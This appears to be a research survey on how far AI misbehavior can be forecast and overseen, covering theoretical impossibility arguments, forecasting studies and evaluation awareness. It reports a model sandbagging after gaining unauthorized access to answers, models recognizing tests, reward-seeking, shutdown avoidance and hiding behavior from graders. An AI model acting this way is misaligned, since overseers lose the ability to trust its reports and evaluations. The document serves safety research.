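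### Predicting one's own decisions

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who hold that alignment presupposes prediction, have a different reason for thinking that prediction may be impossible. If people had a simple method for predicting whether an AI will behave safely, the AI could apply it to itself. It would then know what it was going to decide before it had decided, which they think no intelligent system can do. They call such a method a safety-prediction algorithm, and they use "deliberation" for the weighing of reasons by which an agent makes up its mind. With its supporting claims, the argument runs:

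1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. A safety-prediction algorithm for an AI would predict the results of any deliberation that changes how likely the AI is to bring about unacceptable outcomes.
3. The algorithm has to be simpler than the AI.
4. A sufficiently intelligent AI can use any procedure sufficiently simpler than itself.
5. So the AI could predict such results with certainty, which is impossible. There can be no such algorithm.

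Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that self-prediction is plausibly impossible, though they do not prove it. In their view, even if deliberation is a physical process, understanding the mechanism would not let people predict their own choices sooner than they could make them. They accept that an outsider with a detailed enough brain scan might predict whether someone will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but working out the choice from the scan would take far more computation than making it. They attribute this limit to the structure of reasoning rather than to human minds in particular, because a conclusion depends on the reasons for it and nobody can know it without weighing them.

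However, a safety-prediction algorithm might show only that an AI's decision will fall within certain limits. Someone on a strict budget knows before she thinks about dinner that she will spend less than $30, but she still has to decide what to eat. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could answer that she isn't deliberating about the budget, whereas a truly intelligent AI could reconsider any question, including whether to respect its limits. The argument then depends on whether every advanced AI must be able to reconsider everything. Even if it must, the argument doesn't apply to limits imposed from outside, such as a bank's spending limit on the diner's card.

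The algorithm might also be more complex than the AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a predictor that complex might itself be intelligent, in which case people would need another predictor for it, and so on. They regard a "stupid but complex" predictor as pure stipulation. But a short, stupid program can still take an enormous amount of computing. For example, a program that tests every possible input to an AI needs only a few lines of code. The AI could easily read the code, but it couldn't finish running it in time to learn its own decision early. For any large model, the program would also be far too slow for developers, so the example weakens the argument without giving them a usable predictor.

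Finally, developers might keep the AI from running the algorithm or from reading its own code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this is practical, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that cannot learn a few particular simple things.

Even if all the premises hold, the argument rules out only certainty, and a developer may not need it. To rule out useful predictions, the first premise would have to be that no intelligent system can predict its own deliberation even with high probability. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call that implausible, since a person can be fairly confident that she won't have ice cream for dinner without deliberating about it. They conclude that provably safe AI seems impossible, but that the argument doesn't apply to probabilistic predictions.

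Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still distrust such predictions, partly because the predictions have no proven margin of error and partly because of Conant and Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem. They take the theorem to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI and might be as dangerous. But a controller needs to represent only what it controls. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without a model of the furniture or the people in it. The theorem is too weak a basis for giving up on probabilities, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that it needs further discussion in this context.

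### A program that does harm only if another program stops

The self-prediction argument rests on an intuition about deliberation, but computer science has a similar argument that is rigorous. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) imagine a verifier that can read any AI program and correctly report whether it is aligned. Someone could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned." The verifier would be wrong about this program, so no verifier can be right about every program.

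Alan Turing used similar reasoning in 1936 to prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is known as the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, build on Turing's result:

1. No algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts.
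2. An algorithm that could decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people could also decide whether any program halts.
3. A superintelligent AI can run any program, takes in input as complex as the state of the world, and is able to harm people.
4. So no algorithm can decide in every case whether a superintelligent AI will harm people, and no control method can be sure of stopping it exactly when it would.

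A harm detector that worked on every program would solve the halting problem. Given any program T and an input for it, one can write a new program that first runs T on that input, cut off from the outside world, and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so a detector that judged it correctly would reveal whether T stops. For example, T might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. To judge the new program correctly, the detector would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to do for centuries.

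Turing's theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory, but real computers have finite memory. In principle, someone could follow a real computer from state to state until it either stopped or repeated a state, in which case it would run forever. Melo and colleagues reply that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which would need checking too. The number of possible states also doubles with each added bit of memory, so 300 bits have 2^300 possible states, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

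A more serious weakness is that the theorem concerns a detector that works on every program, while developers need to judge only the one they are about to run. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, but engineers still build reliable calculators. Jaime Sevilla and John Burden raised the same objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They note that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove Pythagoras's theorem.

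An example in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* has since come to illustrate this. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. The paper reported that about 40 programs with only five internal states had resisted every attempt to prove that they run forever. No single method can determine, for every program size, which programs stop, but in 2024 an online collaboration worked this out for all the five-state programs with a computer-checked proof.

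Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the objection by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, so judging it requires judging every program. Sevilla and Burden answer that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary programs. They also question whether a system that ran programs arbitrarily would count as superintelligent. Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program. But people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

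One objection is that such a restriction could limit what AI can be used for. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that people want superintelligent machines for problems like epidemics and climate change, which don't allow such restrictions. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that large language models can already run any program if they have external memory. They accept that the theorem doesn't make safe AI impossible, but they think it means developers must show that their system belongs to a class that people can check.

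Developers can easily leave that class by accident. Melo and colleagues explain that one pass through an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of steps, so it always halts, and in principle a checker could test every input. A chatbot runs the network repeatedly until it produces a marker that ends the text, which might never happen, so developers cap the number of steps. If they then build an agent that calls the chatbot in a loop, the agent might run forever unless they cap that loop too. A capped system may still be misaligned, but a computer could determine whether it is, given enough time.

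The theorem also does not rule out detectors that sometimes make mistakes. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that an approximate method might misjudge machines at an arbitrarily small but nonzero rate. Sevilla and Burden concede that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, even though no theorem proves that they must be.

### Small errors that grow

One source of practical unpredictability is chaos, which can defeat a forecaster who knows a system's rules perfectly. A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If errors grow at a rate k, an initial error of size e becomes e × exp(kt) after a time t. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, so its horizon is about

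(1/k) × ln(tolerance / initial error).

Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds (1/k) × ln(1000), or about 6.9/k, however long the horizon was before.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes an idealized game in which a ball bounces between three round bumpers. With bumpers 2 cm in radius and 5 cm apart, an error in the ball's position grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is too large to tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper. The exponential growth rate k is ln(5), or about 1.6 per bounce, so measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

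Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use chaos to argue that even a superintelligence could not predict some things, perhaps including how people would respond to its attempts to manipulate them. The same mathematics applies to people who try to predict an AI:

1. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially.
2. Nobody can measure the state of an AI and its surroundings perfectly.
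3. An advanced AI's behavior depends on chaotic processes, either inside it or around it.
4. So nobody can predict its behavior past a certain horizon, and better measurement barely extends that horizon.

Weather forecasting shows that assuming exponential error growth can be too optimistic. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that errors as large as those in current forecasts double in about a day. If all errors grew exponentially at that rate (k of about 0.69 per day), measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by ten days. But tiny errors grow much faster, starting in storm clouds. Selz and Craig ran a detailed simulation several times from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual error. In the first 12 hours, the variance of the wind between runs rose about 100,000-fold. A thousandfold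 smaller error means a millionfold smaller variance, so most of the improvement was lost within half a day. Each further gain in precision adds less time, and the forecast horizon approaches a limit of about two weeks.

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, dispute that limit. They took GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, and adjusted the starting state of each forecast until the forecast best matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. But they had to know the later weather to find those starting states, and the same states reduced errors by at most 21% in a different model. It is not yet known whether anyone can find such states in time for a real forecast. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a horizon measured with one method as a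 law of nature.

Exact copies of an AI program can come to differ when they run, because computers round numbers and the rounding can vary with the hardware. So although developers can avoid the initial error of an imperfect measurement by copying the program, small errors can still enter later. These may die out or grow until the model's output changes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports key signatures of chaos in the internal dynamics of language models. Much larger differences come from the users, websites and other agents that an AI deals with, whose states nobody can copy.

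A system's statistics may be predictable even when its exact behavior is not. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations of more than about ten days ahead do worse than historical averages for the same place, but that the averages remain a fair guide. Similarly, a developer might know how often an agent breaks a rule without knowing when it will next break one. Such estimates fail if the statistics change unpredictably, or if the system can settle into several quite different patterns depending on how it starts, and either might happen with an agent that keeps learning after its release.

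An agent may also steer around the chaos or suppress it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that the unpredictability of an unsteered ball doesn't limit a player's skill. Heninger himself notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps, where they can predict its path. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, which can swing chaotically but stands upright when vibrated fast enough.

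Suppose errors grow fivefold at each step of a task, and the agent then removes nine-tenths of the error. Each step therefore halves the error, and the agent ends up where it meant to go. Someone who knows the agent's goal can then predict the outcome, even if nobody could have predicted what would happen without the corrections.

### What each argument rules out

| Argument | What it rules out, if its premises hold | What it leaves open |
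|---|---|---|
| Vinge's principle and Yampolskiy's proof | Action prediction: getting every move right in a rich domain, without a copy of the system or comparable computing power | Outcomes, rates and properties |
| World models | Action prediction, where the choice depends on something only the better model contains | Outcomes if the goal is known, rates and properties |
| Self-prediction | Property prediction: a simple method that shows with certainty that an AI's deliberation will never lead to unacceptable outcomes | Rates, and limits that hold whatever the AI decides |
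| Halting problem | Property prediction by a single method that works for every program | Properties of particular programs, and rates |
| Chaos | Action and outcome prediction past the horizon, unless something corrects the errors | Rates if the statistics are stable, and properties |

Only chaos can undermine predictions of how often a behavior occurs, and only when the statistics shift. Developers can therefore still hope to forecast how often a new system will misbehave, and they can test those forecasts against its later behavior.

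## How far ahead AI behavior can be forecast today

Since 2025, several research groups have forecast how often AI models would misbehave and then checked the forecasts against what the models did. Some forecasts concern heavier use of a model the forecasters already had. Others concern the next model in a series, or a stronger model not yet trained on the data in question. If AI behavior becomes harder to predict as capability grows, forecasts about later or stronger models should be less accurate than forecasts about heavier use of an existing one.

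### More use of the same model

The shortest forecast is whether a model would repeat an answer it has just given if someone asked the same question again. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained forecasters to estimate this from one run of the model's written reasoning. Other forecasters estimated how much the answer depended on each part of the question. The trained forecasters predicted small models better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did, though both read the same reasoning as ordinary text. Each forecaster started as a copy of the model it predicted, and starting from random weights instead made its forecasts worse.

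Two far more capable systems predicted a small model less well than a trained copy of that model did. Prediction evidently depends on more than the predictor's intelligence, and familiarity with the system may matter more.

Developers also want to know about behavior too rare to show up in tests. A company may test a model on a thousand requests and then release it to people who send billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate how the model will behave across the larger number of requests. A model's replies to the same request vary, so a request that it nearly always refuses may occasionally get a harmful answer. They call the chance of this the request's elicitation probability and study how the highest values grow as the number of requests grows.

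Jones and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to study record-breaking floods. They give each request a score of −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability that the request elicits the dangerous behavior. Under fairly general conditions, the highest score among n requests should rise linearly with ln(n) once n is large enough. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to larger n.

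Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the most dangerous 1% each get a harmful answer at least once in a million attempts, and the worst gets one once in 10,000. Going from the worst request in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore reduces the exponent in these odds by a third, from 6 (one in 10^6) to 4 (one in 10^4). If the trend continues, each further tenfold increase in requests reduces it by another third. The worst of 10,000 requests should then get a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. These forecasts would give the developer reason to worry even if the test had produced no harmful answers.

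Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written requests for each. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, including some with only 100 test requests, it was that close 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer to its developer than it is. This happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical requests.

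The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid shutdown in multiple-choice questions when given one of 100,000 different instructions about its role. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any instruction were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18 when no instruction in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

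These are good results for a hundredfold extrapolation, but the model and the source of the requests stayed the same. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when people change what they ask, as attackers will do on purpose and ordinary users will do as they discover what a model can do.

### The next release

When a new model is released, both the system and the way people use it change. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to forecast a new model's misbehavior. Researchers take real conversations that people had with the previous model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write that reply instead. An AI grader then counts how often the new replies fall into each category of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader counts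 how often the new model's replies to real users fall into those categories.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the researchers committed to forecasts in 20 categories before they looked at the outcomes. The final forecasts were not strictly made in advance, because the researchers had improved the simulation after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

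OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that, among categories of misbehavior whose real rate changed by at least half, the simulation was right 84% of the time about whether the rate would rise or fall. OpenAI's usual tests use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, and they cover only disallowed content. In that area, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases with a large change, and the usual tests in 7. The simulation's estimated rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or as 6.7.

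The obvious baseline for forecasting a new model's behavior is to assume that it will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The GPT-5.4 simulation scored better than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. In an earlier version of the analysis, the simulation had the better average, though not significantly. That lead disappeared after correcting a typing error in one baseline figure, which had been entered as 74 cases per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

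A forecast of no change is hard to beat because in many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2. Rates typically varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Of the 11 categories where the rate did change by at least half, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. These are the categories developers care about, but nobody knows beforehand which they will be, and selecting them afterward favors the simulation because the no-change forecast is by definition badly wrong in all of them.

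Twenty categories for one model are too few to establish that the forecast horizon is shorter than one release. The simulation also usually gets the direction of change right, which the baseline doesn't predict. A forecaster could combine the two by starting from the old rate and adjusting it in the direction the simulation predicts.

The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit the method's reliability. They attribute the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, because simulating GPT-5.4 on its own conversations produced a similar error. They estimate that with a perfect environment,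 the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If so, better engineering could remove most of the error, and it is weak evidence that the model itself was unpredictable.

Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehavior that appeared during these releases. It arrived with GPT-5.1, and an automated search through simulated replies would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind would occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies, and they found none. The prediction assumes that their search detects any new behavior that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 replies. The search's one success, with calculator hacking, is weak evidence for this assumption because that behavior was fairly common.

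The method cannot forecast most rarer failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. The method also cannot detect behavior that its graders miss. The same grader measures both the forecast and the outcome, so if a model learned to hide some behavior from the grader, both figures would fall and the forecast would still look accurate.

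The forecasts were less accurate when Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with older conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75 times to 2.44 times, and the direction was right about 64% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, examined the same data in more detail. They found that 95% of the estimates were within about a factor of 11 of the real rate, even though the chats were two to three years old. But six categories connected with agents, such as promising to work in the background or misrepresenting finished work, had errors about 37 times larger than the rest. People rarely gave chatbots agent tasks in 2023, so the models had few chances to fail in these ways when tested on the old conversations.

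The same problem will affect any successor that people use in new ways. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

Agents are also hard to simulate because they act on real systems. A coding agent may read files, send network requests and change a live system hundreds of times in one task, and letting an unreleased model do this could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. So the researchers had a second AI imitate the tools' responses, using the original code and records of past tool use. A third AI tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 12% of the time. With all the extra information available to the second AI, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

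All of this requires a finished model to write the replies, so it could not have helped OpenAI decide in August whether to start its largest training run.

### Models that recognize tests

A forecast based on tests assumes that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Current models are good at noticing the difference, an ability or tendency that researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and tasks and asked which were tests. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests correctly. It mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The tests often had simple giveaways, such as an exam-style question or a request to put the answer in a file called solution.py.

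A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked for signs of this in the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how someone might be checking or grading it in 62% to 76% of cases in alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

Such reasoning can change what a model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

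Models rarely mistake replayed conversations for tests, at least for now. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.1% of them as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. But ordinary conversations seldom give a model a chance to escape human control or sabotage its developer. To study what a model would do with such a chance, researchers usually have to invent the situation, and models recognize invented situations as tests more often. Forecasts are therefore less reliable for irreversible failures than for everyday misbehavior.

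### A stronger model, before training

Small changes in training have caused some of the most surprising AI behavior in recent years. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues studied fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, could make it behave badly in conversations about quite different subjects. They called this emergent misalignment.

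Other researchers have since reproduced emergent misalignment many times. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models were fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data, and 27% to 35% of their answers to questions outside those fields were misaligned. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, but researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. The measured rates also change considerably when a different judge scores the same answers, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

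Researchers have started forecasting the effects of fine-tuning without needing to understand their causes. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions drawn from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including deception, flattery and sabotage. Before the fine-tuning happens, the forecaster must predict whether training a given model on a given dataset will increase a particular failure by more than harmless training would. To determine the correct answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure, 20 times over.

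They score forecasters mainly by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If one case is picked at random from those in which the failure increased and another from those in which it did not, AUROC is the chance that the forecaster gave the first case the higher probability, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a forecaster who says 2% for every case in which the failure increased and 1% for every other case also scores 1.

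Seventeen frontier models, asked directly for a probability, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own behavior did worse than chance, at 0.45. The researchers' own system, which they call the decomposed forecaster, scored 0.80. It combines four numbers:

- how often this kind of failure increased in earlier experiments
- how strongly the dataset pushes toward this failure, as judged by an AI that reads it
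- how broadly the dataset pushes toward bad behavior in general
- how often the model already fails in this way before training

A simple statistical formula, fitted to past results, turns these four numbers into a probability. When the researchers gave the same numbers to GPT-5.6 Sol, it ranked the cases almost as well as the formula (0.79), but its probabilities were much less accurate. Its average squared error was 0.206, against 0.134 for the formula. About 22% of the cases were positive, so always predicting 22% would have given an error of about 0.17, lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

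The first number alone reaches an AUROC of 0.71, higher than any frontier model that was simply asked for a forecast. Some failures are much more common than others, and knowing which ones helps a lot with forecasting. But the number is no better than chance at identifying the riskier of two datasets, so the forecaster has to read the data to judge that.

Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five most capable, using datasets that were also new. The overall AUROC was 0.80, the same as when they divided the models and datasets at random. If forecasts became less accurate as capability rose, the first score should have been lower. This is the best direct evidence against such a decline, over the range that these models cover.

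It is unclear how much the study proves. Three of the four numbers do not depend on the model being predicted, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is. A forecaster that uses little information about the model will not get much worse when the model changes. The models to be predicted were also weaker than the frontier systems in the forecasting contest, so the study did not test whether a predictor can forecast a model smarter than itself. Finally, the study covered fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time and measured the results with multiple-choice questions, while frontier training is vastly larger and relies heavily on reinforcement learning.

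A different approach uses a model's internal activity to predict the effects of training before it happens. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) runs the model on the proposed training data, averages its internal activity, and adds that average to the model's activity while it answers test questions. This roughly imitates what training would do. The paper tests the method on data that looks harmless but gives a model odd preferences. For one dataset that makes a model fond of pandas, the method predicted that the model would name the panda as its favorite animal 26% of the time, and after training it did so 30% of the time. For Ronald Reagan as favorite leader, the method predicted 22%, but the trained model named him 98% of the time. For New York as favorite place, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the rate fell to 3%. These predictions are the best from a range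 of settings, and a developer could hardly have picked the right settings without already knowing the results of training.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its detailed alignment scores afterward. Emergent misalignment, which came as a surprise in 2025, is now partly predictable. That is encouraging, but researchers began to forecast it only after someone had discovered it by accident. A benchmark of 16 known failures provides little evidence about failures that nobody has found yet.

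### Errors without a pattern

Some AI errors may be hard to predict because they follow no pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models will fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being "a hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They run a model on the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behavior, and variance is how much its behavior scatters around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance the model's incoherence. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose average is right but whose individual answers scatter has an incoherence of 1.

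The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less clear. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that steps toward the lowest point of a curve. As network size increased, their ability to identify the right target improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path toward it.

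Part of this comes from how incoherence is measured. Suppose a model's programs fail a certain check at random half the time. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the bias is 0.5 and its square 0.25. The variance is also 0.25, so incoherence, which is the variance divided by the sum of the two, is 50%. If a better model fails only 10% of the time, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance 0.09, so incoherence rises to 90% even though the better model's behavior varies less. Incoherence can rise simply because the consistent errors have gone and a few random ones remain.

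Random errors make single actions and outcomes hard to predict, but a developer can still measure how often they occur by repeating a task, and can reduce them by averaging several answers. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that averaging works on science questions, where variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. Averaging helps less when an agent takes actions that can't be undone, such as deleting files.

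The researchers expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal. However, their tasks all had a clear right answer and, in their view, no serious flaw in what training rewarded. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they would worry that consistent errors come to dominate as models improve.

### Whether theory can extend the horizon

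Developers can forecast a language model's average error in predicting text by measuring much smaller models. The error falls roughly as N^(−α), where N is the size of the model and α is a constant. But developers can't tell from this average when a particular ability or habit will appear. A comparable law for behavior would be very useful, and several researchers are looking for one in reinforcement learning.

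Højmark and colleagues looked for a trend during training in whether a model does what its developers want or what it thinks the grader will reward. The two usually coincide, so the model's ordinary behavior doesn't show which one it is following. They therefore trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completed tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other, these preferences were swapped. They then gave both copies a task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

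They applied this to snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. With an earlier snapshot, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finished tasks broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy that believed it rewarded honesty did so 24% of the time. With a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 programming tests, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied.

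Højmark and colleagues expect this to continue as companies scale up reinforcement learning, because pleasing the grader works almost everywhere. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a mathematical toy model, gives a reason to agree. Thinking about what the grader wants earns reward in every kind of task, while a trick suited to one kind earns reward only there, so more varied training gives reward-seeking a greater advantage. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still win if the training is varied enough. The boundary between winning and losing is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales.

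*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology to follow any trait through training, including one that nobody meant to reward. In its simplest form, the equation puts the change in a trait's average at

covariance of trait and fitness ÷ average fitness

In training, an answer's fitness is the factor by which one training step multiplies its probability. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and these happen to be rewarded enough to have a fitness of 2, while the rest have a fitness of 1. Average fitness is then 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, and the covariance between flattery and fitness is 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.16. The equation divides the covariance by average fitness, so flattery rises by 0.16 ÷ 1.2, or about 13 percentage points, to 33%. In a simple simulated learner, a trait that merely correlated with good answers rose as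 the equation implied, and one that correlated with bad answers fell.

The equation is closer to an accounting of current changes than to a long-range forecast, because the covariance has to come from the current model on the current tasks, and both change as training proceeds. It also can't predict the appearance of a trait that no answer displays, because such a trait has no covariance with anything.

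These theories predict a direction, which helps developers choose how to train, but they don't yet predict how often a given successor will deceive someone. If they are right about the direction, forecasting becomes harder. A model that seeks reward is fairly predictable while a grader is present, since it does whatever it expects the grader to approve of. Højmark and colleagues point out that without a grader, the approval it was pursuing is undefined. Good behavior under observation would then be little evidence of good behavior elsewhere, however many observations a developer had.

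### How quickly forecasts decay

None of the studies discussed here uses a single metric to measure how forecast accuracy declines as the capability gap grows. Jones and colleagues count how many forecasts fall within a factor of ten, Williams and colleagues use ratios of rates, and Chen and colleagues mostly use AUROC. An AUROC of 0.80 for fine-tuning can't be ranked against a median error of 1.5 times for ChatGPT. Because the studies also forecast different behaviors, their results shouldn't be combined into a single curve.

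Two comparisons come close. The WildChat results use the same measure for recent and older conversations, and the error is larger for older ones. But only the users' requests are old, since the new model writes the replies. Chen and colleagues' test on stronger models does vary capability and shows no decay, but its forecaster's predictions depend little on which model they are about.

A proper test seems feasible. Researchers could take a series of models, fit a forecaster to the weakest few, and fix its forecasts for all the stronger ones at once. They would then score the forecasts separately at each step up in capability, against the same simple baseline. The forecaster would have to be weaker than the stronger models, or the test would leave out the case that worried Vinge and Yampolskiy. Chen and colleagues' benchmark already contains much of the necessary data.

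Nobody knows how far ahead any important behavior can be forecast, because nobody has measured how accuracy changes as forecasts reach further. Neither the people who expect forecasts to start failing nor the developers who expect them to hold for several more generations have measurements to support their view. Today a developer can defend only an estimate of fairly common misbehavior, in familiar uses, for a model that is already trained and one release beyond the last. An alignment strategy that needs only such estimates has some evidence behind it, provided that people check each forecast against the outcome before they take the next step. A strategy that depends on predicting the rate of a rare and disastrous act, or the behavior of a system two or three generations away, needs a justification other than the forecasting record.

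## Oversight by weaker judges

Overseeing an AI seems to require less foresight than forecasting its behavior, because a judge only has to decide whether an output is good after the AI has produced it. How much this helps depends on what the judge looks at and when.

Suppose a city uses an AI to retime its traffic lights. An engineer could approve the AI's plan before the lights change, judge the traffic a week later, or read the AI's reasoning while it works. To approve the plan, she has to foresee what it will do to the traffic, which is an outcome prediction, but she doesn't have to invent the plan herself. To judge the finished work, she only has to recognize a bad week of traffic, but she must know beforehand that the city can repair any harm a week of mistakes will do. To judge the AI by its reasoning, she has to recognize a bad aim and know that this AI writes down what actually drives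 its choices, but she doesn't have to foresee any particular action.

### Why checking can be easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone given the answer, 83 and 97, can confirm it with one multiplication. Logical arguments are also often easier to check than to produce. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) explains that producing one requires discovering a whole chain of deductions that holds together, while checking it only requires testing whether each step follows. The multiplication works however intelligent the solver was, so the judge doesn't need to predict anything about the solver.

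Few tasks have checkers that are accurate, use few resources and are hard to fool. According to *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), such checkers exist only where formal rules determine the answer, as in mathematical proofs, running programs and games. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites research in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them on some tasks.

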